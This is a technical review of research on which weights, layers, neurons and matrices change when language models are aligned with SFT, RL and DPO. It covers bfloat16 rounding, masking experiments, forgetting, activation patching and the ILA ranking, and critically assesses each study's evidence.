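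During reinforcement learning, the optimizer changes nearly all of the weights, but most values in the released bfloat16 copy are the same as before. That copy still shows the new behaviour, so a sparse set of changes can evidently be enough to produce it. Which weights belong to that set depends partly on rounding, since a change appears in bfloat16 only if it is large enough relative to the weight.

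Rounding also makes the result of the retraining experiment less surprising. In this kind of training, the model computes with the rounded copy of its weights. If a weight's rounded value never changes, changes to its unrounded value can't affect any output or gradient, so freezing that weight should leave the run almost the same. Small differences can still arise, for example from weights that changed during the run and later returned to their old values. The retrained model would therefore probably be nearly identical even if the masked weights had no special role in the new behaviour.

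The hidden changes are tiny, but they affect a very large number of weights and can have a large combined effect, possibly on old skills as well as new ones. Gao and Gao tested a single optimizer step on 64 logic puzzles, with a learning rate of one millionth. With float32 weights, the model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The bfloat16 copy was still at 0.19 after three steps, because rounding had removed nearly all of the change.

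Over longer runs, Gao and Gao estimate that the rounded copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. They replaced ordinary rounding with a rule that is correct on average and trained on the resulting copy, which raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points across 25 matched pairs of runs. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no difference in performance between the formats, so the effect of rounding seems to vary with the task and set-up. In some runs, the float32 master scored 12 to 50 points below its rounded version, so a study of freezing should test the same copy that people will use.

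### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that the locations of the visible changes follow a real pattern. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the changed positions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 between runs, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the output matrix. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

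To explain this, they propose a "three-gate theory":

1. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so each step changes its output probabilities only a little. This limits the size of the weight update.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers that small update away from the main directions of each matrix, where changes would disturb the outputs most.
3. Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the remaining ones look sparse.

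Under the first gate, the length of a small update is at most about √(2K/μ). Here K is a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after one step, and μ is the lowest curvature of the outputs along any direction the update can take.

The claim behind the second gate, that updates avoid a matrix's main directions, rests on measurements rather than proof. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small update can't rotate these directions or change their strength by much, but that is true of any small update, including one that points straight along a main direction.

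For those measurements, the researchers approximated each matrix by its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the approximation "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights and more small weights than expected by chance. Rounding alone could produce some of this pattern, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. When the researchers excluded principal weights that were small, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights fell further, but rounding would have that effect too.

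Comparing whole matrices avoids this counting problem. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning barely rotated the main directions, while SFT rotated them much more. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores. Two Llama 3 8B models aligned with DPO and with the related method SimPO also kept their main directions, so the pattern isn't limited to mathematics. These comparisons don't control for update size, though, and a smaller update would rotate any matrix less.

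Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern depends on the particular numbers in the weight matrices. In chosen layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the value and output matrices so that the two rotations cancelled, and in one layer they also reordered the attention heads. This changed individual weights but not the function the model computed. After reinforcement learning, the changed positions in the altered layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers.

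Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained weights steer the update. It also implies that a mask found this way is specific to one set of weights, because two models with identical behaviour can change in different places.

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared the updates in two pairs of mathematics models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair were trained separately from the same starting point. In each layer, the two updates were nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one was almost no help in predicting the direction of the other. In the 7-billion pair, 11.53% of all weights had changed in both runs, and about half of these (5.60% of all weights) had moved in opposite directions, as would be expected if each direction were random. By contrast, when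 a mathematics model and a programming model were trained from the same starting point, only about a tenth of the shared changes were in opposite directions.

The disagreement matters when the models' weights are averaged. The two 7-billion-parameter models had a mean score of 76.3 on a mathematics test, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 63.0, below the starting model's 71.5. By contrast, averaging the weights of two SFT models of the same size produced a model that scored well above their mean. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce similar skills through quite different weight changes, so there is no single correct update for a mask to find.

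### Training only principal or only non-principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also tested masks calculated from the starting model alone, without a full training run. They used each mask while improving a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score on four sets of competition problems. The shares exclude the model's input and output embeddings.

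| Weights trained | Share trained | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

With half the weights free in each case, training the non-principal weights beat training the principal ones by about 1.5 points at both stages. It also matched training a random selection of nearly three quarters of the weights. In a related result, Zhu and colleagues found that a LoRA variant that starts from the principal directions gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

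However, no mask beat training all the weights, and the advantage of the best mask over a random one is uncertain. After 500 steps, the mask of non-principal or small weights led a random mask of the same size by 1.5 points overall. Almost all of that lead came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, where it scored 40.3 and the random mask scored 34.7. The two masks tied on the largest test, and the random mask was slightly ahead on another. There is only one result per mask, so it isn't clear whether a different random seed would change the order.

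These experiments measure how well a restricted run learns mathematics, but they don't test whether it keeps other skills. Their one measurement that bears on forgetting is how far the model's output probabilities moved from the starting model's. The model was also learning to solve problems rather than to follow human preferences. The later section on sparse masks covers experiments with SFT and DPO.

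### Whether forgetting follows the weights or the outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might preserve old abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the best predictor of forgetting and reached a different conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning forgot less.

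They then ran a smaller experiment that they could repeat many times. A three-layer network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then learned only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of output probabilities could achieve a perfect score. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

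The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model's outputs and the trained model's outputs on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation. The total size of the weight changes explained only 34%. Weighting the changes by Fisher information raised this to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the divergence in outputs explained 71%.

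The Fisher result is consistent with the local model in the previous section. Explaining 58% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, within the range that *MixSD* found in language models. Sensitivity-weighted changes do help predict forgetting, but in this experiment the change in outputs predicted it much better. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report how much variation sparsity explains. They reject sparsity as an explanation because it vanished in float32 while performance stayed the same.

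They also changed the SFT training outputs directly and found that the choice of outputs mattered more than the algorithm. For the digit task, they calculated the set of correct answers closest to what the starting model already produced and used it for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

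Their comparison of four algorithms on the science task is the most relevant to preference training. Two of the algorithms trained on the model's own answers and preserved old abilities well, even though one of them ignored incorrect answers. The other two, SFT and SimPO, trained on answers from elsewhere, and they changed the outputs more and caused more forgetting. Yet in Mukherjee and colleagues' count, SimPO's updates were sparse, leaving 76% to 91% of the weights unchanged. A sparse update therefore doesn't seem to guarantee good retention, though this evidence is only suggestive because the models and settings differ.

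The output measure may not hold generally. Shenfeld and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, taught them new skills rather than alignment, and say they can't explain why changing outputs on one task should damage performance on another. The advantage of reinforcement learning may also be smaller than they found, since Joshi and colleagues closed a similar gap by using a better learning rate for SFT.

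Researchers training with masks can compute this measure during training without testing old skills, as Zhu and colleagues did in their mathematics runs. They used the divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment (93%). Training only the non-principal or small weights followed full training most closely, so they considered that mask the best. But if output change predicts forgetting, a model trained with that mask should forget about as much as a fully trained one. Training only the principal weights changed the outputs more slowly, and the model in that run also learned the least mathematics.

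## Locating alignment in finished models

Reinforcement learning changes a similar share of the weights in almost every layer, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the layers near the output most. Changes in the middle layers, though, are most closely associated with better results, and copying activations from an aligned model into an unaligned one has the most effect there. The size of SFT's changes might suggest training only the layers near the output, but neither that nor the evidence about the middle layers establishes which layers to train.

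### Where SFT changes a model, and where the changes seem to help

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared released models before and after SFT. They used Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. OLMo2 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave both versions of each model the same texts and compared their activations layer by layer.

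One of their measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each version of the model, it builds a table K of how similar every pair of texts looks at a given layer. It then centres the two tables and compares them:

CKA = ⟨K_before, K_after⟩ / (‖K_before‖ ‖K_after‖)

The top line multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. A score of 1 means the two versions arrange the texts the same way. In OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the two versions' average activations was below 1.0 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five. SFT therefore shifted the final activations a long way but mostly preserved their arrangement.

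The weights changed in a similar pattern. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the update to the attention matrices had a length of about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last layer.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, ran SFT 1,070 times on 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten English datasets of general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language tasks. To find the layers whose changes went along with better results, they correlated the size of the weight change at each depth with the overall gain in accuracy. Most of their analysis covers ten of the models and 12 benchmarks.

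The weight changes were larger in layers closer to the output, but they correlated most strongly with accuracy gains about 60% of the way through the model, and the correlation at that depth held in all the models. Different models' weight changes were also most similar in the middle layers. From about 60% depth onward, the activations for the training texts varied along more independent directions after SFT than before.

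This correlation doesn't show that changes in the middle layers cause the gains. A dataset that suits a model could both change those layers and raise the scores. Harada and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered a lot, and that models gained more from training text they could already predict well. The scores also combine mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following, so they don't measure alignment alone. Harada and colleagues suggest that updating only the middle layers could be more efficient, but their experiments don't compare that with updating every layer.

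### Why a large change may not matter

How much a weight changes during training is a poor guide to its importance, partly because the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient that always has the same sign can therefore change more than one with a large gradient that keeps switching sign.

Activations are also misleading because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a difference that arises in layer 5 is still part of the input to layer 30. The differences can accumulate with depth even if training changes every layer's weights by the same amount.

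*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested how much of the depth profile comes from the size of the updates. It measured how much the activations changed at seven depths in 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change increased toward the output. This held even when every layer had the same learning rate.

Billa then added a control. After each training step, the program rescaled every layer's update so that

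‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

Here ΔW is the update to the layer's weights, W. Rescaling keeps the direction of each update but gives all layers the same relative step size. If the late layers change more only because they receive larger updates, the slope should disappear after rescaling.

The table shows results for next-token prediction at two sizes of two model families. A positive slope means activations changed more near the output. In sequential layers, such as Llama's, attention feeds into the feed-forward part, while in parallel layers both parts read the same input.

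| Model | Layer design | Slope in ordinary training | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Equal steps removed the slope in Pythia-160m and more than halved it in OPT-1.3B, but made it steeper in the other two models. So update size explains some of the depth profile, but how much varies by model. Billa attributes the remaining slope to the structure of the model's representations, though accumulation from layer to layer could also contribute. None of these runs used instruction tuning or preference training, so they show only that the usual profile can arise without a special link between late layers and alignment.

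### Swapping and averaging weights

Moving a layer's weights from one model into another is a more direct test of the layer's importance. Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the base models with the same blocks from the SFT versions, and vice versa. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

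They report the same general pattern across models and tests, but the differences are tiny. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, a difference of 0.003 is about 42 answers. MMLU also measures knowledge, so a swap could transfer a lot of instruction following without affecting the score. And a transplanted block sits among blocks it wasn't trained with, so a lower score may reflect a poor fit rather than a lack of useful changes.

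Averaging is a gentler way to recombine two models. Lin and colleagues, who found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF preserved old skills well, also varied the average by depth. For part k of the model, the combined weights are

combined weights = (1 − α_k) × starting weights + α_k × aligned weights

Setting α_k to 1 keeps the whole alignment update in that part, and setting it to 0 removes it. Like masking an update after training, a value of 0 isn't equivalent to freezing that part from the start. (Half Fine-Tuning, which a later section covers, resets half of the weights between rounds of training, so the model can adapt again.)

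In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, and measured its old skills with commonsense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The trade-off between reward and old skills differed markedly between groups of layers. In the layers nearest the input, averaging consistently improved both reward and old skills, so the full alignment update had apparently changed those layers too much even for alignment.

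Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of two classifiers, each relying on its own set of features. Any feature can fail with some probability. The averaged classifier uses both sets, so when the two tasks are similar, features learned for one provide a backup for the other. When the tasks are unrelated, this benefit is smaller or absent. They argue that averaging helps most in low layers because those layers perform functions that many tasks share, such as representing words. This explanation is plausible, but the theory concerns classification rather than text generation.

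They used the finding to develop Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which divides the model into a few parts and chooses a separate α for each to maximize reward at a given alignment tax. They report a better trade-off than with a single α for the whole model, including for Mistral-7B and for models trained with PPO or DPO. A partial reset of the low layers helped after all the layers had trained together, but freezing those layers from the start might not help as much.

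### Copying activations from an aligned model

Activation patching leaves the weights alone and transfers what they compute. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied it to pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer, y₊, to the other, y₋. For a prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model on both answers and calculate the margin, log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x).
2. Run the aligned model on the same text and save the activations at each layer.
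3. Run the base model again, but replace its activations at one layer with the saved ones. The later layers continue from there with the base model's own weights.
4. Calculate the margin again. The increase is the causal effect of the activations at that layer.
5. Repeat this for every layer and average the effects over many prompts.

Chaudhury used 80 pairs of answers and one pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model increased the margin mainly in a narrow group of middle layers. Substituting random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect, and copying base activations into the tuned model also changed little.

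To try to confirm the location, Chaudhury used LASSO, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from how far the activations at each layer had moved. Of the 16 layers (numbered from 0), only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment depends on a single middle layer. But the negative sign means that larger movement at layer 8 went with a smaller effect, which is hard to reconcile with the change there producing the alignment.

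Such a patch also tests more than one layer. The output of layer 8 includes everything that the earlier layers added, so copying it transfers their combined effect and can't show which of those layers' weights matter.

The same reasoning makes the weak effect in late layers puzzling. If we copy the full output of the tuned model's last layer into the base model, only the final normalization and the output table remain, so the base model should behave almost exactly like the tuned one, and the effect should be close to the whole difference between them. If the late effect is small while the middle effect is large, the middle patch must increase the margin by more than the tuning did, so the result doesn't measure what share of the tuned model's alignment passes through the middle layers. The paper describes the tuned model both as trained with DPO and as supervised fine-tuned, so the finding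 doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) patched individual neurons and tested complete answers. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with SFT and then with DPO for harmlessness. To find candidate neurons, they ran each model on the same text before and after DPO and ranked its feed-forward neurons by the root mean square difference in their activations.

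Generating a complete answer requires patching activations at every token, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each step, Chen and colleagues ran the DPO model on the text so far and saved the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the SFT model on the same text, replacing its activations for those neurons with the saved ones, and added the token it predicted to the text. A separate model scored the finished answer for safety, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

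Patching the 20,000 highest-ranked neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored more than 90% of the DPO model's safety by this score. That figure seems to compare final scores rather than improvements over the SFT model. On the BeaverTails test, for example, the patched Gemma model scored −12.6 and the DPO model −13.6, but the SFT model scored −8.2 without any patch. Patching therefore recovered 81% of the DPO model's improvement over the SFT model. The table gives this share for all three models, calculated from their reported scores on four tests of harmful requests.

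| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

These are still large effects for so few neurons. Choosing the same number of neurons at random in each layer had no effect, so the result depends on which neurons are chosen, not just on which layers they are in. The sets of neurons selected in five training runs with different random seeds also overlapped by more than 95%.

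However, Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which here learned only a scaling factor for each feed-forward neuron and left the original weights frozen. Any change in behaviour had to come through those neurons, so the experiment can't compare them with attention. They say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the result. Their DPO runs are also an example of restricted training. In Llama 2 7B, training about 350,000 scaling factors was enough to move the BeaverTails score from −2.4 to −11.8.

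They also offer an explanation for the conflict between safety and helpfulness, which they call the alignment tax. (Elsewhere in this text, that term means a loss of general knowledge or skill.) They trained separate models with DPO for harmlessness and for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly in both. In Llama 2 7B, copying those neurons' activations from the helpful model into the harmless one raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 but worsened the safety score by 9.7. The reverse improved safety by 12.9 and reduced helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern.

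If the two goals need different activations from the same neurons, freezing the other neurons won't resolve the conflict. The overlap with reasoning neurons was much smaller, which is more encouraging for protecting that skill. But Chen and colleagues identified the reasoning neurons by which ones changed during preference training on reasoning, and these may not be the neurons the starting model used to reason.

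### From finding a part to training it

Even a reliable patching result doesn't show that the part it identifies is a good one to train. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit when changing a fact.

Their main result has a weakness, because the edits succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tested except the last. Much of the variation that they attribute to the choice of layer probably comes from the failure of that last layer. Success varied so little among the other layers that there was little left to predict by tracing.

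Their further experiments are a better test. They used four editing methods on several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one already stored in the model. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task used the same kind of corrupted prompt as the tracing.

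Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If the same is true of alignment, as it may be, patching would identify the layers that one training run happened to use, and another run with different frozen layers could use different ones. But the comparison is loose, because these edits changed single facts in feed-forward layers, while alignment training uses thousands of examples to change behaviour across many topics. Some later evidence is also more favourable to localization. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, components located after a full SFT run were better to train than random ones, although components located in the starting model usually weren't.

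Two of the studies above tested their own measurements by training only selected layers. Billa put LoRA in the layers whose activations had changed most, in random layers, or in all layers, with about the same number of trained weights each time. The models were BERT-base and Mamba-130m, both tiny by current standards. LoRA in the most-changed layers beat LoRA in random layers in four of six comparisons, but LoRA in all layers did at least as well as either in every case.

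Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo2 model into five equal segments and applied LoRA to some of them, again keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. The table shows the best result they describe for each of the three larger models on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. Segments are numbered from the input.

| Model | Best segments | Score | LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 2 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
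| OLMo2-13B | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| OLMo2-32B | 2 and 3 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Training only the first or last segment of the model was worse. Training only the first segment gave scores of 0.22 on the 13B model and 0.25 on the 32B model. On the 1B model, training only the last segment gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for training all layers. The layers near the output, where SFT made its largest changes, were therefore not the best ones to train. This agrees with the correlations Harada and colleagues found.

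The size of the advantage is less certain. Zhao and colleagues recommend training the layers between 20% and 80% of the model's depth, and report an improvement of up to 10.2% over standard LoRA. That figure comes from training only one fifth of the layers in the 7B model. Training the whole recommended range improved the 13B model by 3 percentage points. The best segment also differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the scores favours restricted training, because LoRA in all layers involved no choice of placement. Mathematics is also a new skill rather than alignment. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, training the middle of the 13B model again worked best (0.477 for the layers between 40% and 50% of its depth), but training the first tenth worked nearly as well (0.450), and training the last tenth was much worse (0.382).

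Zhao and colleagues also argue that training the middle layers protects what the model learned in pre-training. Their evidence is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the 13B model's perplexity was 14.53 before training, 14.54 after training segments 3 and 4, and 14.70 after training all layers. The gap between the two trained models is only about 1%, and predicting instruction prompts is not a test of general knowledge. They also don't report how much the model learned when only these two segments were trained, so the smaller change in perplexity could mean that it learned less.

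## Training only the weight matrices ranked most important

The seven weight matrices in a layer have different functions, so freezing a whole layer is coarse. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) rank the matrices individually with a method named ILA, then freeze the lowest-ranked ones. They use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter produced small gains in nearly every experiment. It is less clear that the ranking caused the gains, because they compared it with random selection on only one model and dataset.

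They first split the matrices of Llama 2 7B into attention and feed-forward groups and applied LoRA to one group at a time. The training data was LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, and Vicuna, a set of single-turn prompts.

| Matrices trained | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
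| Query, key, value | 42.65 | 5.13 | 3.35 |
| All four attention matrices | 42.03 | 5.21 | 3.31 |
| All three feed-forward matrices | 43.06 | 5.40 | 3.41 |
| All | 43.18 | 5.43 | 3.45 |

Training only the feed-forward matrices worked almost as well as training everything. Training only attention was worse on every test, including MMLU, so freezing more of the model didn't preserve more knowledge here. The comparison slightly favours the feed-forward matrices because they are larger, so LoRA of the same rank gives them about 38% more trained parameters.

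### How ILA scores a matrix

ILA has five steps:

1. Train the model with LoRA on every matrix until the loss is stable. In Llama 2 7B there are 225 matrices, seven in each of the 32 layers plus the output table.
2. Freeze both the model and its LoRA updates, and multiply each matrix's update by a gate between 0 and 1.
3. Learn the gates by gradient descent on the alignment data.
4. Rank the matrices by their gate scores.
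5. Go back to the starting model and train it again, either with the lowest-ranked 25% of matrices frozen or with only the top 10% to 30% free.

In steps 2 and 3, the weights of matrix i are

W_i = (starting weights)_i + σ(s_i) U_i

where U_i is the finished LoRA update, s_i is the score, and σ turns the score into a gate. If G_i is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the matrix, the gradient with respect to its score is

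∂L/∂s_i = σ(s_i) (1 − σ(s_i)) ⟨G_i, U_i⟩

The score therefore rises when a larger update would lower the alignment loss. It doesn't measure the effect on old skills, so it corresponds only to the a_i part of the ratio a_i²/h_i.

The formal definition of ILA also limits how many gates can be open, but Shi and colleagues drop this limit in the version they solve, so nothing in the optimization favors closing gates. A low score therefore means only that a matrix's update helps less than the other updates, and removing it could still make the model worse.

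They also prove that the gates are stable once training has settled. Let γ_t be the gates after one gradient step of size η, starting from fixed values and using the model at training step t. Then

‖γ_t+1 − γ_t‖ ≤ η (Q L₂ + L₁) R ε

Here ε limits how much the loss changes between training steps, Rε limits how far the weights move, and Q limits the length of the weight vector. L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the loss and its gradient can change.

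The theorem compares neighbouring training steps and covers a single step of gate learning, whereas the search uses 128 batches of data. It also assumes that the weights barely move once the loss is stable, but weights can keep moving while the loss stays flat. Two sets of gates can be close and still rank the matrices differently. The theorem doesn't show whether different datasets give the same ranking or whether the matrices ranked low are safe to freeze, so both need to be tested experimentally.

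### Gains from freezing the lowest quarter

The table shows results after training on No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions and answers written by people. "Frozen" means the lowest-ranked quarter of the matrices stayed fixed.

| Model and method | MMLU, all trained | MMLU, frozen | MT-Bench, all trained | MT-Bench, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 44.58 | 45.78 | 4.02 | 4.33 |
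| Llama 2 7B, full | 45.72 | 45.98 | 4.18 | 4.37 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 61.95 | 62.14 | 4.68 | 4.87 |
| Mistral-7B, full | 61.05 | 61.75 | 4.55 | 4.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 64.95 | 65.43 | 4.58 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 64.44 | 65.00 | 5.11 | 5.23 |

Shi and colleagues repeated this on LIMA and on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 answers written by GPT-4, and tested Llama 2 13B on two of the datasets. Across all 20 comparisons, freezing raised MT-Bench every time, by an average of 0.16, and MMLU in 19, by an average of 0.58. The average change on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was zero.

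Each gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The MT-Bench scores average three evaluations, but the paper gives no measure of their spread. The first row of the table also appears in a later experiment with the same MMLU, HellaSwag and Vicuna scores but different MT-Bench scores, 3.98 and 4.15 instead of 4.02 and 4.33, which cuts the gain from 0.31 to 0.17. Freezing scored higher in all 20 comparisons, which random error would rarely produce, so the effect is probably real. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share models, datasets and a ranking made on No Robots.

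It is also hard to tell how much of the alignment tax the method removes, because the paper doesn't list scores for the starting models. *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for them on the same kind of MMLU test, with 45.87 for Llama 2 7B and 60.12 for Mistral-7B. If the two set-ups are comparable, LoRA lowered Llama's score by 1.29 points and freezing recovered 1.20 of them. However, full fine-tuning with nothing frozen lowered it by only 0.15 points, and also scored higher than ordinary LoRA on MT-Bench. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from that particular LoRA run rather than from training every matrix. Mistral scored higher after training than before, so it had no measured loss to recover.

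### Training only the top-ranked matrices

In Mistral-7B, LoRA on the top 30% of matrices did about as well as LoRA on all of them, scoring 61.89 on MMLU (61.95 for all) and 4.75 on MT-Bench (4.68 for all). With only the top 10%, MMLU was 62.09 and MT-Bench fell to 4.39, so freezing more of this model made it a worse assistant without preserving noticeably more knowledge.

A test with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, was more encouraging. After training on LIMA, Llama 2 7B scored 43.06 on MMLU with all matrices trained, 43.48 with the top 75% and 44.01 with the top 30%. Training only the top 30% instead of all matrices barely changed the MT-Bench score (3.01 against 2.98), but lowered the Vicuna score from 5.31 to 5.17. This is close to a comparison at equal alignment, but the test covered only one model and one small dataset.

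Training only 30% of the matrices cut the memory needed for full fine-tuning from about 79 to 33 gigabytes, but for LoRA only from 32 to 28. Ranking the matrices requires first training all of them for at least a quarter of a normal run, so the method saves computation overall only if people can reuse the ranking.

### Testing the claim of 90% overlap

Shi and colleagues argue that a ranking computed on one dataset can be reused on others, because the top 75% of matrices ranked on different datasets have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.90. They infer that alignment teaches a model similar things whatever the data.

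Sets this large overlap a lot by chance. If two random sets each contain a share p of the matrices, they have about p² of all the matrices in common, and together they cover 2p − p². The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

which is 0.6 for p = 0.75. The last column of the table converts each overlap into the share of the frozen quarter that two rankings have in common.

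| What differs between the rankings | Jaccard overlap | Frozen matrices in common |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (two random sets) | 0.60 | 25% |
| Dataset | 0.89–0.93 | 83–89% |
| Random seed | 0.91–0.92 | 86–88% |
| Starting value of the gates | 0.78–0.88 | 63–81% |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 | 67–77% |
| Model (Llama 2 7B or Mistral-7B) | 0.66–0.75 | 39–57% |
| After 1% of training or later | 0.69–0.70 | 45–47% |

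The agreement between datasets is far above chance, and about as high as the agreement between two random seeds on one dataset. The overlap between models is much weaker. With an overlap of 0.70, two rankings would have a little under half of their frozen matrices in common, compared with a quarter by chance. Rankings made after 1% of training overlap about as weakly with the final ones, so they are a poor guide to them.

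The ranking partly reflects the procedure, because changing the starting value of the gates, an arbitrary setting, altered it more than changing the dataset did. All three datasets teach general instruction following, and none contains preference data or focuses on refusing harmful requests. Showing that the ranking is specific to alignment would require comparing it with one for an unrelated task on the same model. Shi and colleagues ranked the matrices of a Qwen model on two mathematics datasets, and the two rankings had an overlap of 0.86, but they didn't rank that model's matrices for alignment. The high overlaps could come from properties of the model that affect any fine-tuning.

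Importance does differ between tasks when measured in other ways. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) ranks whole layers using a form of activation patching. Early layers ranked highly in every model tested, but the importance of layers between 30% and 60% of the model's depth varied most between commonsense and mathematics tasks.

Reusing a ranking from one dataset on another did work within the same model. Mistral-7B trained on LIMA scored 5.38 on MT-Bench with the LIMA ranking and 5.34 with the No Robots ranking, but 5.21 with the Alpaca-GPT4 ranking. (GPT-4 graded these answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.) But the high overlaps apply only to the top 75% of matrices. Much of the memory saving comes from training only the top 10% to 30%, and the paper doesn't report how much those smaller sets overlap.

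### Whether ranking beats a random choice

Shi and colleagues compared ILA with simpler choices for Llama 2 7B on No Robots, freezing the same number of matrices each time.

| Matrices frozen | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 59.46 | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 59.71 | 5.72 | 3.96 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 59.11 | 5.62 | 3.89 |
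| First | 44.02 | 59.32 | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Last | 44.61 | 59.21 | 5.65 | 3.99 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 45.78 | 59.65 | 5.90 | 4.15 |

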